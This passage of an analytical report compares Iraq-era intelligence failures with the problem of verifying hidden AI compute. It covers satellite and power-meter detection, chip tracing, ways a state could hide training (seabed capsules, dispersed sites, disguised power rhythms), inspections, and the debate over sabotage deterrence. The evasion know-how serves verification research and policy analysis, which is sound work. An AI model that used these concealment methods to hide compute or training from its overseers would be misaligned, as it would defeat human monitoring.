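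Once the war began, North Korea used it to argue against accepting inspections and disarmament. The ruling party's newspaper wrote that the country "would have already met the same miserable fate" if it had accepted them, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. On 6 April the foreign ministry said that allowing disarmament through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". It added that even a non-aggression treaty, until then its central demand, would not prevent a war, according to the Mail & Guardian's *North Korea to put faith in deterrence* (2003). In June the state news agency, KCNA, openly threatened to build nuclear weapons in *DPRK 'Nuclear Deterrent Force' To Be Built If US Maintains 'Hostile Policy'* (2003). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

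These events are weaker evidence than they seem that North Korea sped up because of Iraq. It made its statements while bargaining with Washington, its June threat was conditional on American policy, and it kept seeking the kind of promise it had called worthless. Jentleson and Whytock see the same fear of being overthrown in the joint principles that North Korea agreed with the United States and four other governments in September 2005. The war probably hardened North Korea's position and gave it a persuasive public excuse. The date of the test doesn't show whether it would have come later without the war.

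### Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and admit inspectors. American soldiers had captured Saddam six days earlier, and Cheney called Libya's decision "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said Saddam's capture had nothing to do with it. Jentleson and Whytock trace the decision to secret talks that began in 1999. They show that Libya was buying nuclear equipment while it negotiated.

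| Date | Talks | Nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2000 | Libya offers to end its forbidden programmes. The United States gives priority to the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, and the talks stop in 2000. | Libya receives two advanced centrifuges and orders 10,000 more. |
| 2001 to 2002 | Talks resume in October 2001. In August 2002 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, gives a British minister positive assurances about the weapons. | Libya obtains a bomb design and tests centrifuges without nuclear material. |
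| March 2003 | British officials think Libya is ready "to deal for real". | Purchases continue. |
| October 2003 | Libya lets American and British technical teams visit its weapons sites. | The United States and its allies seize centrifuge equipment on a ship bound for Libya, the *BBC China*. |

Talks alone did not stop the programme, since Libya ordered most of its centrifuges after offering to give them up. Gaddafi may have wanted something to bargain with, or a weapon in case the talks failed. Fear of invasion had not stopped the programme either, as centrifuge equipment was still on its way to Libya six months after American troops took Baghdad.

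The seizure made it much harder for Gaddafi to negotiate while keeping the programme. The Robb-Silberman commission called it a critical factor in his decision to open the sites. One observer said the Libyans "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". The technical teams arrived soon afterwards, so the deal was already well advanced when American soldiers captured Saddam in December.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force mattered in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs, but was probably not the most important factor. Libya's oil industry depended on American equipment, and under sanctions its engineers were searching junkyards for parts. Gaddafi also repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States wanted him to change his policies and was not trying to remove him. Some American officials did want to remove him, and the British helped to keep one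 of them, John Bolton, off the negotiating team.

The evidence about assurances is strong, because the Libyans raised them at every stage, from the Lockerbie trial to the final agreement. It is harder to show that Gaddafi would have settled in 2003 without the war, because serious bargaining over weapons began in the same month as the invasion. Fear may well have hurried a deal that sanctions and years of talks had made possible.

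In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. According to Israeli analyst Zimmt's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), Khamenei took this as proof that Iran had been right to refuse Western demands, and compared the concessions offered in return to "a lollipop for children". Common Dreams' *Libya intervention more questionable rear view mirror* (2013) reported that North Korea felt vindicated and that Iranian hardliners were citing Libya to argue against any nuclear concessions.

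Nobody knows whether keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 he had centrifuge parts and a blueprint. Intelligence agencies thought he might be able to build a warhead by 2007, but later decided they had overestimated him. The Libyan example made American promises to other governments less believable, though it did not stop Iran from accepting limits on its own programme in 2015.

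### Iran's halt in 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA found in June 2003 that Iran had broken its reporting obligations, and in September it gave Iran until the end of October to correct the breaches. In October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors.

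Four years later, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They attributed the halt primarily to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret work, according to the text reproduced in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*. They also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

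The agencies wrote this estimate with the Iraq failure in mind. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a study published by the CIA, they had almost finished a draft in June 2007 that still said Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new information arrived, and they delayed the estimate to check it. They applied the source checks introduced after Iraq, considered whether Iran had planted the information, and added an annex of alternative explanations. The final text had 1,500 source notes.

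Even so, many readers misunderstood the estimate. The agencies reported the halt in the opening sentence but explained only in a footnote that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared enrichment work, which would largely determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. They put the halt first because it was the biggest change from their earlier view, and they expected the estimate to stay secret. Bush, who decided to publish the key judgments, later wondered whether analysts had tried so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq that they had underestimated Iran.

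Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 give his suspicion some support. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Iran had an approved and funded plan to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. By late 2003 it had finished a weapon design, but hardly any of its centrifuges were running. The order to stop covered large sites that outsiders might identify. The programme's leaders then gave some of the remaining research a civilian purpose and did it openly, and kept the rest secret because it had no believable civilian use.

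Arnold and colleagues saw only documents that Israeli officials had selected, and none of them read Farsi. Iran says the archive is a fake, but Arnold and colleagues found it convincing because it was so detailed and matched what was already public. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018), an American research group that also relied partly on Israeli officials, goes further, saying that Iran's work on weapons did not stop after 2003. Both accounts are compatible with Iran having ended its plan to make five weapons. They suggest that the American agencies were right about a major change but used too strong a word for it. The documents mostly end in the mid-2000s, so they reveal little about what Iran did later.

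Iran's reason for giving the order is still disputed. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger pointed out that by the autumn of 2003 American troops had overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbours, Afghanistan and Iraq. He suggested that Iran's leaders had decided to be careful. The news agency IPS answered that nobody was then threatening Iran with military action or sanctions over its nuclear work.

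The timing of Iran's halt fits the exposure of its secret sites slightly better than it fits the invasion. If the invasion alone had frightened Iran, it would probably have stopped in April or May, just after the quick American victory, but it stopped around the IAEA's deadline. Iran also stopped the work that inspectors were most likely to find and continued some of what it could hide, as a government afraid of discovery would. But the invasion of a neighbour over suspected weapons probably made discovery look much more dangerous to Iran's leaders, and the result was a smaller and better hidden programme.

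### How one war can push states in opposite directions

A government that wants above all to avoid an attack has to compare the risk of being attacked before it finishes a weapon with the risk of being attacked even after it gives up the programme. The invented figures below show how the choice can vary.

| Government | Chance of attack if it continues | Chance of attack if it disarms | Safer choice |
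|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a weapon | 20% | 40% | Continue |
| Far from a weapon | 70% | 40% | Disarm |
| Far from a weapon, but distrusts all promises | 70% | 80% | Continue |

In 2003 North Korea was probably in the first position. Its conventional forces discouraged an attack, and on 30 April it hinted that it might already have nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 30 April, 2003* (2003). Libya was in the second position, and the assurances it received made disarming look even safer. Gaddafi's fall in 2011 moved other governments towards the third.

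Iran made a fourth choice, to stop short of a weapon while keeping the ability to build one. Khamenei believed that this ability would deter an attack without the penalties of having a bomb, but it did not prevent the wars of 2025 and 2026. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. That does not prove the capability caused the attacks, because Iran's allies were also collapsing in those years and its missiles had failed to deter Israel. But a state close to a weapon gives its enemies a reason to attack while it still has no bomb to deter them.

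### What Iranians have said since the strikes

Many Iranian politicians have concluded that Iran should have built the bomb. Zimmt, who works at an Israeli security institute, reports that 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons in September 2025. One of them, Ahmad Naderi, said that only leaving the NPT, adopting a policy of ambiguity and finally testing a weapon could spare Iran the fate of Iraq and Libya.

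A month later Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb. According to Arnold and colleagues, a document in the archive indicates that a committee he belonged to in that decade approved building one. If the document is genuine, his remark wrongly implied that Iran had not chosen to build a bomb at the time.

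Other Iranians disagree. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten attacks on nuclear-armed states or their forces to show that the bomb does not prevent war. Zimmt answers that the bomb may still prevent attacks that threaten a government's survival. Since the 2026 war, some officials have argued that control of the Strait of Hormuz protects Iran better than a bomb would. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, called it more important than "dozens of atomic bombs". Zimmt warns that some of these reassuring statements could be meant to hide secret work on a weapon.

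The calls to leave the NPT grew louder in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September the IAEA adopted a resolution in favour of referring Iran to the UN Security Council. Ten days later Rezaei, by then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran might reconsider its membership but had made no decision, according to Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and to build the "necessary" deterrent, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Three days later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV.

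All this is better evidence of anger and bargaining than of a decision to build a bomb. Threatening to leave the treaty is easy and may discourage another attack. Rezaei used the threat that way on 1 November, in Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Iran's actions are more informative. Zimmt reports that after the 2025 strikes it worked to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at another underground site, known as Pickaxe Mountain. In July 2026 Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) judged that Iran's main negotiating positions had barely changed and that it still refused to give up enrichment. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear programme but have not persuaded its leaders to abandon it.

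### Two lessons about openness

Iraq was invaded after it had disarmed, which suggests that disarming does not make a government safe. North Korea drew a version of this lesson in April 2003, before anyone outside Iraq could be sure that the weapons were gone. The Iraq Survey Group's later findings strengthened the argument, as did Iraq's cooperation with inspectors in the weeks before the invasion.

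The other lesson is that Iraq's denials had no credibility because of its earlier concealment. Ellen Laipson wrote for the Arms Control Association that Iraq had defied inspectors so often that analysts would have needed definitive new evidence to believe it had changed. The Iranian newspaper *Shargh*, quoted by Zimmt, used this lesson to argue against nuclear ambiguity. It warned that Iraq's ambiguity had aroused the suspicions that led to the invasion, and that Iran was too exposed to sustain such a policy for long.

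A government that learns only the first of these lessons will refuse inspectors and arm itself, but one that learns only the second will disclose everything early, while it still has weapons or equipment to hand over. Libya could do this in 2003, and its confession was believable because the visiting teams found more nuclear activity than they had expected. Iraq had almost nothing left to surrender because it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991.

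Zimmt estimates that Iran still has about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could show to inspectors. They would learn more from weighing and sealing that stock than from any official statement. But Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes the calls to leave the treaty to a loss of confidence in international safeguards after the attacks on nuclear sites. Iran's leaders have reason to fear that whatever they show to inspectors will become a target.

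## Judging suspected covert AI compute: how it differs from Iraq's dual-use sites

A state that wanted to build an advanced AI system in secret would have to hide many specialised chips and the data centres that power and cool them. Researchers call this hidden hardware covert compute. A large AI project would be harder to hide than the weapons plants Iraq was thought to have, but analysts who found one would have more trouble working out what it was for.

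### What a large AI project needs

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of chips together for months. Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume about 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, or about 100 MW for 100,000.

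The site also needs substations or its own generators to supply this power, and cooling equipment because nearly all of the power turns into heat. The chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders therefore have several things to look for or count, whereas in Iraq they were looking for a few trailers.

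### Searching for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to disguise them. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a large array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have even one. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

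The 10 MW figure rests on a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The usefulness of a nationwide search also depends on how many other buildings the program wrongly flags. Suppose it checks 10,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides a data centre. If it flags that building and 1% of the others, analysts will have about 101 suspects, only one of them real.

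The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about satellites. It warns that even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too ordinary for analysts to identify without knowing their location. Satellite images are better for checking on known sites. In April 2025, for example, a developer announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but images suggest that they were still unfinished in August.

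Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency miners and some factories, and a rival state is unlikely to open its utilities' records. The state could also generate power on site, though the generators might reveal the data centre. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although its permits covered only 15.

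Insiders could reveal a site that no satellite would pick out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Analysts could check an insider's report of a 100 MW data centre more easily than Curveball's story, because the building the insider named should have cooling and a power supply to match.

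Public records of data centres have large gaps. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of them. They add that some governments deliberately under-report such projects.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to set a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster:

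1. Manufacturers have made 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group.
2. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.
3. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.
4. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

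The last step is a judgment, since nobody has yet done the extra tracing. The limit of a million is also high. Epoch AI often counts in H100-equivalents. If these totals do the same, a million would be close to the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the calculation would rule out only a secret site larger than any known one.

Analysts may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch AI had identified house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large ones. A government could take over a well-known company's chips on its own territory, and they would still count as traced. To estimate the most that a particular state could be hiding, analysts would need to know how many chips it has and how many of those are at sites they can watch.

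Estimates for a single country are still imprecise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. If the true figure were at the top of that range, inspectors could locate 460,000 and still miss a secret project of 100,000. Smuggled chips and chips made in China would add to the total. Domestic production should stay fairly small for some years, because Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer, is short of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

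A count of the chips inside a country also misses those that its companies rent abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China had remote access that year to foreign data centre capacity equivalent to about a million H100s. A government would probably not run its most secret project on a foreign company's computers, but it could move ordinary work there and free its own chips.

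If analysts could narrow these gaps, they would learn much more from a failed search than they did in Iraq. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They then account for all but 50,000 of the rival's chips, and estimate that if the project existed, there would be a 10 per cent chance that their count was wrong enough to hide it. Their estimate that the project exists should fall to about 4 per cent. If they were instead looking for a few trailers, with a search that would miss them 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower a 30 per cent estimate only to about 29 per cent.

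People could also misuse such a limit. Many officials treated the gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts as a hidden stockpile, and they could make the same mistake with a million untraced chips, although most might belong to small companies that nobody has surveyed. The limit will also become less useful if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this, and conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of any agreement that would fail first.

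### Underwater and scattered sites

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The cluster would need about 75 to 100 steel capsules of 2 MW each. Submarine cables could supply the power, and seawater would cool the chips. The main obstacle is repair. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians fix many common faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reseating a connector.

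Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to detect. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would usually disperse the heat before it warmed the surface enough for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up the capsules' sound, and ships and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies. Construction would be easier to spot, because only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

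The study also shows how to test an excuse for a search that finds nothing. Analysts who suspected an undersea site could check where the cable-laying ships had been. Iraq analysts never tested their excuses about mobile plants this way.

A state could also divide its chips among many small buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical as methods improve for distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 100,000 in total. Each site would draw only about 5 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. But more sites would mean more staff, deliveries and network connections. If each site had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that all twenty stayed secret would be only 12 per cent. Even so, finding one site would reveal only a twentieth of the project.

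### What outsiders measured at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn about a site they already know. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain how Epoch AI estimated its capacity. Researchers counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and from that calculated how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for up to 286 MW. Three of them appeared to be running, based partly on coloured blurs in the images that showed cooling fans turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks the site over time, allows for empty racks and puts the capacity in operation at 170 MW.

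Nobody outside could see the chips, so Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. On that basis it estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, even though the site is known and well photographed. Epoch AI published its range and calculations, so readers can judge how much the estimate depends on the assumption about chips. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq included little information that would let readers make a similar judgement.

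Horinger was never secret. Construction began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and a local government notice helped the researchers date one of the buildings. Their success is little evidence that they could find a hidden site. The images also could not show what the computers were doing, so Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's documents to infer that the servers were mainly for training and running large models. They think the campus probably has many kinds of users.

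### What the chips are for

The table compares the dual-use equipment in Iraq with its nearest AI counterparts.

| | How common is innocent use? | Does the purpose show from outside? | How fast can the use change? | What could an inspector settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Common: many armies' rockets use the same alloy | No, though the dimensions are a clue | Slowly: centrifuges need reworked tubes and many other parts | Whether workers are making them into rockets |
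| Chemical plants | Very common | Rarely: trucks and guards are ambiguous | Faster, but with different ingredients and some new equipment | What the plant makes, and sometimes what it made before |
| Mobile laboratories | Fermenters are common, but trailers carrying them are rare | No | Quickly, if the equipment is already on board | What samples contain, if anyone finds the vehicle |
| AI chips | Very common | No | Almost at once, with new software | How many there are and where |
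| Large data centres | Common: there are several hundred or more above 10 MW | Size often shows, but use does not | Almost at once, with new software | The number of chips and, with instruments, whether they are training a model |
| Dispersed clusters | Very common: small data centres number in the tens of thousands | No, and the sites may not stand out at all | Almost at once, if fast connections exist | Only what happens at the site visited |

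Iraq could not have turned its tubes into centrifuges quickly, but the operators of a data centre used to answer customers' questions could start training a military model there with little more than new software. It is therefore harder to infer an owner's intent from what the equipment can do for AI than it was for the tubes.

Finding a large data centre should barely change an analyst's estimate of whether a rival has a secret AI project, because the rival would probably have built it even without one. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a data centre's location may not even show which country is using it, because customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely.

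A data centre that somebody had tried to hide would be more suspicious, but there could be innocent reasons for hiding it. American export controls give Chinese buyers a motive to conceal purchases of advanced chips, whatever they want them for, just as UN sanctions gave Iraq a motive to conceal its purchases of tubes. A government might also hide an ordinary data centre because it feared an attack.

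With AI, it may be unclear which purposes are forbidden. UN resolutions specified which weapons Iraq could not have, but limits on AI development are still mostly proposals. A model trained to write software may also be good at breaking into computer networks, and an observer might be unable to tell which of the two it is being trained for.

Instruments at a known site could help show whether AI is being trained there. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a way to recognise that rhythm in simulated readings from a single power meter. When the operator did not try to hide it, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An alarm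 would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 96, whereas the ratio for Iraq's order of aluminium tubes was close to 1.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each step, was still detected 87 per cent of the time over a full day. If analysts thought there was an even chance that a site was secretly training a model this way, a day without an alarm should lower their estimate to about 12 per cent. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

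Nobody has tested these figures at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. The meter has to be at the site, so the method can't find a hidden data centre. It can distinguish training a model from running one, but not a commercial model from a military one. The meter also records only what happens after it is installed. UN inspectors in Iraq could test samples scraped from a floor for traces of earlier work, but a finished computation leaves no such traces, only whatever records the operator has kept.

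### Declarations and inspections

Proposals to verify limits on AI would work much like the UN system in Iraq. States would declare their chips and data centres. Under Scher and Thiergart's simplest plan, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Inspectors could check how operators used the chips by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. They could also limit the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still be used to answer users' questions but could not exchange enough data with other groups to join a large training run.

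Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The checks that depend on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

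An opening declaration would be especially important, because inspectors would check everything they found later against it. A state that scrapped old chips before inspectors arrived, or lost its purchase records, might be unable to prove what it had done, as Iraq was after 1991. The simplest precaution would be to keep worn-out chips until an inspector had counted them.

Some proposals risk repeating the mistake analysts made over Iraq, when they took obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a state that refused to cooperate was breaking the rules. Teague and colleagues think that a state's refusal to allow seabed microphones or regular underwater surveys would arouse strong suspicion of concealment. But Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left, and a state with valuable commercial or military secrets would have good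 reasons to restrict access to its data centres. Baker and colleagues also offer the safer option of treating refusal as a breach of procedure, which would let the other side respond without claiming to know that a secret project exists.

Inspectors would inevitably learn more than whether a state was complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. An inspector at a data centre might learn how quickly a rival can mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. Daley expects governments to restrict access for this reason, and he expects opponents of an agreement to use the remaining doubt to demand more access. He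 argues that how much doubt to accept is a political choice, which cannot be settled with any instrument.

Inspectors would also have to find a violation early. In Iraq, inspectors supervised the destruction of illegal missiles that had already been built. But if they discovered a forbidden AI model only after its training had finished, the state might already have copied it to computers they didn't know about.

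## Deciding whether to strike an AI project suspected of being hidden

A government that fears a hidden AI project has a reason to act before it is sure, because inspectors might come too late. One much-debated proposal is based on the expectation that governments will do so, and is meant to make the threat stabilizing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would let one state dominate the rest. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and governments that expected this would hold back. The proposal calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Its ladder of possible attacks has five rungs:

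1. Espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

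All this assumes that rivals can see what they are attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a serious project to need a huge data centre. They think a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Putting the data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only serves consumers.

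"Superintelligence Strategy" says that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The most alarmed rival can therefore decide to strike even if the others see no threat. Suppose five rivals watch a harmless project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one. The chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41 per cent. Real governments share intelligence, so their errors are less independent, which would lower that chance. But before the Iraq war, sharing helped to spread the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons.

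Strategists in Washington now openly discuss the fourth rung. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, could affect competition between the United States and China. In September 2026 its author, Jacob Stokes, said US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures to stop a Chinese breakthrough. Those measures could include strikes on data centres, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Stokes conceded that strikes could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should respond by attacking targets in the United States.

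Whatever one thinks of the strikes, Stokes is right to ask early what intelligence they would require. A government that sets its standard of proof during a crisis can easily lower it to fit the evidence it has.

### What rivals can see

Rivals can count chips and data centres from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress may depend just as much on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. Senior US officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it far more cheaply than leading American models. Counting chips could also raise a false alarm if China stockpiled them for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistook this for a race to superintelligence.

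It is also hard to set a red line for a strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that nobody can mistake a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step clearly calls for a response. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

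The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that sabotage would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the arrangement can stay stable only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. They think states can probably do both today, but may not always be able to.

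Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, proposing a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can still work, since no state has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. They add that if all other communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. They accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but blame this on the race to superintelligence, which they think would be more dangerous without MAIM.

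They are right that states would misread each other in any such race. But their red line is an activity inside computers, which satellites cannot see, so a government would need spies or inspectors to know that a rival had crossed it.

Part of their reply also repeats a mistake made over Iraq. If a rival protects its project against attack and refuses demands for transparency, they write, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state that expects sabotage has good reason to protect even harmless data centres. Suppose a state racing for dominance would protect them 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent state under the same threat 70 per cent. An analyst who saw the protection should then raise the probability that the state is racing for dominance from 50 per cent to only 56.

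### Whether states would fight over AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They see several reasons to doubt AI would lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk over AI if a rival's system were clearly improving itself rapidly.

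They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, and say that much of the lobbying behind that idea comes from American technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A government that based its starting estimate on such claims would be relying on sources with a stake in its decision, as the Pentagon did when it accepted informants from Iraqi exiles who wanted an invasion.

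A state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises are weak evidence, because a dominant state would have little to fear from breaking them, and its leaders or their aims might change. Spending money to show goodwill also proves little, since an aggressive government would gladly pay to be left alone until it was strong enough. A more promising but untested option is for the state to put valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise.

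The strongest assurance the United States could give would be to build only AI systems that could not or would not help crush another country. But it would then have to prove that it had no other systems hidden. Iraq faced a similar problem in 2003, when it could not show that it had no weapons left. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance would also help. A rival may already doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use that power to destroy other governments. Increasing any of these doubts makes a preventive attack less attractive.

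### An invented case

Suppose a government suspects a nuclear-armed rival of secretly training a powerful AI model. The numbers in this example are invented. A technician who fled the rival country says he installed chips in a hall beneath a disused aluminium works. Spies obtained electricity records showing that the works is using 120 megawatts nobody can explain. The rival also cannot account for 100,000 of the chips it bought.

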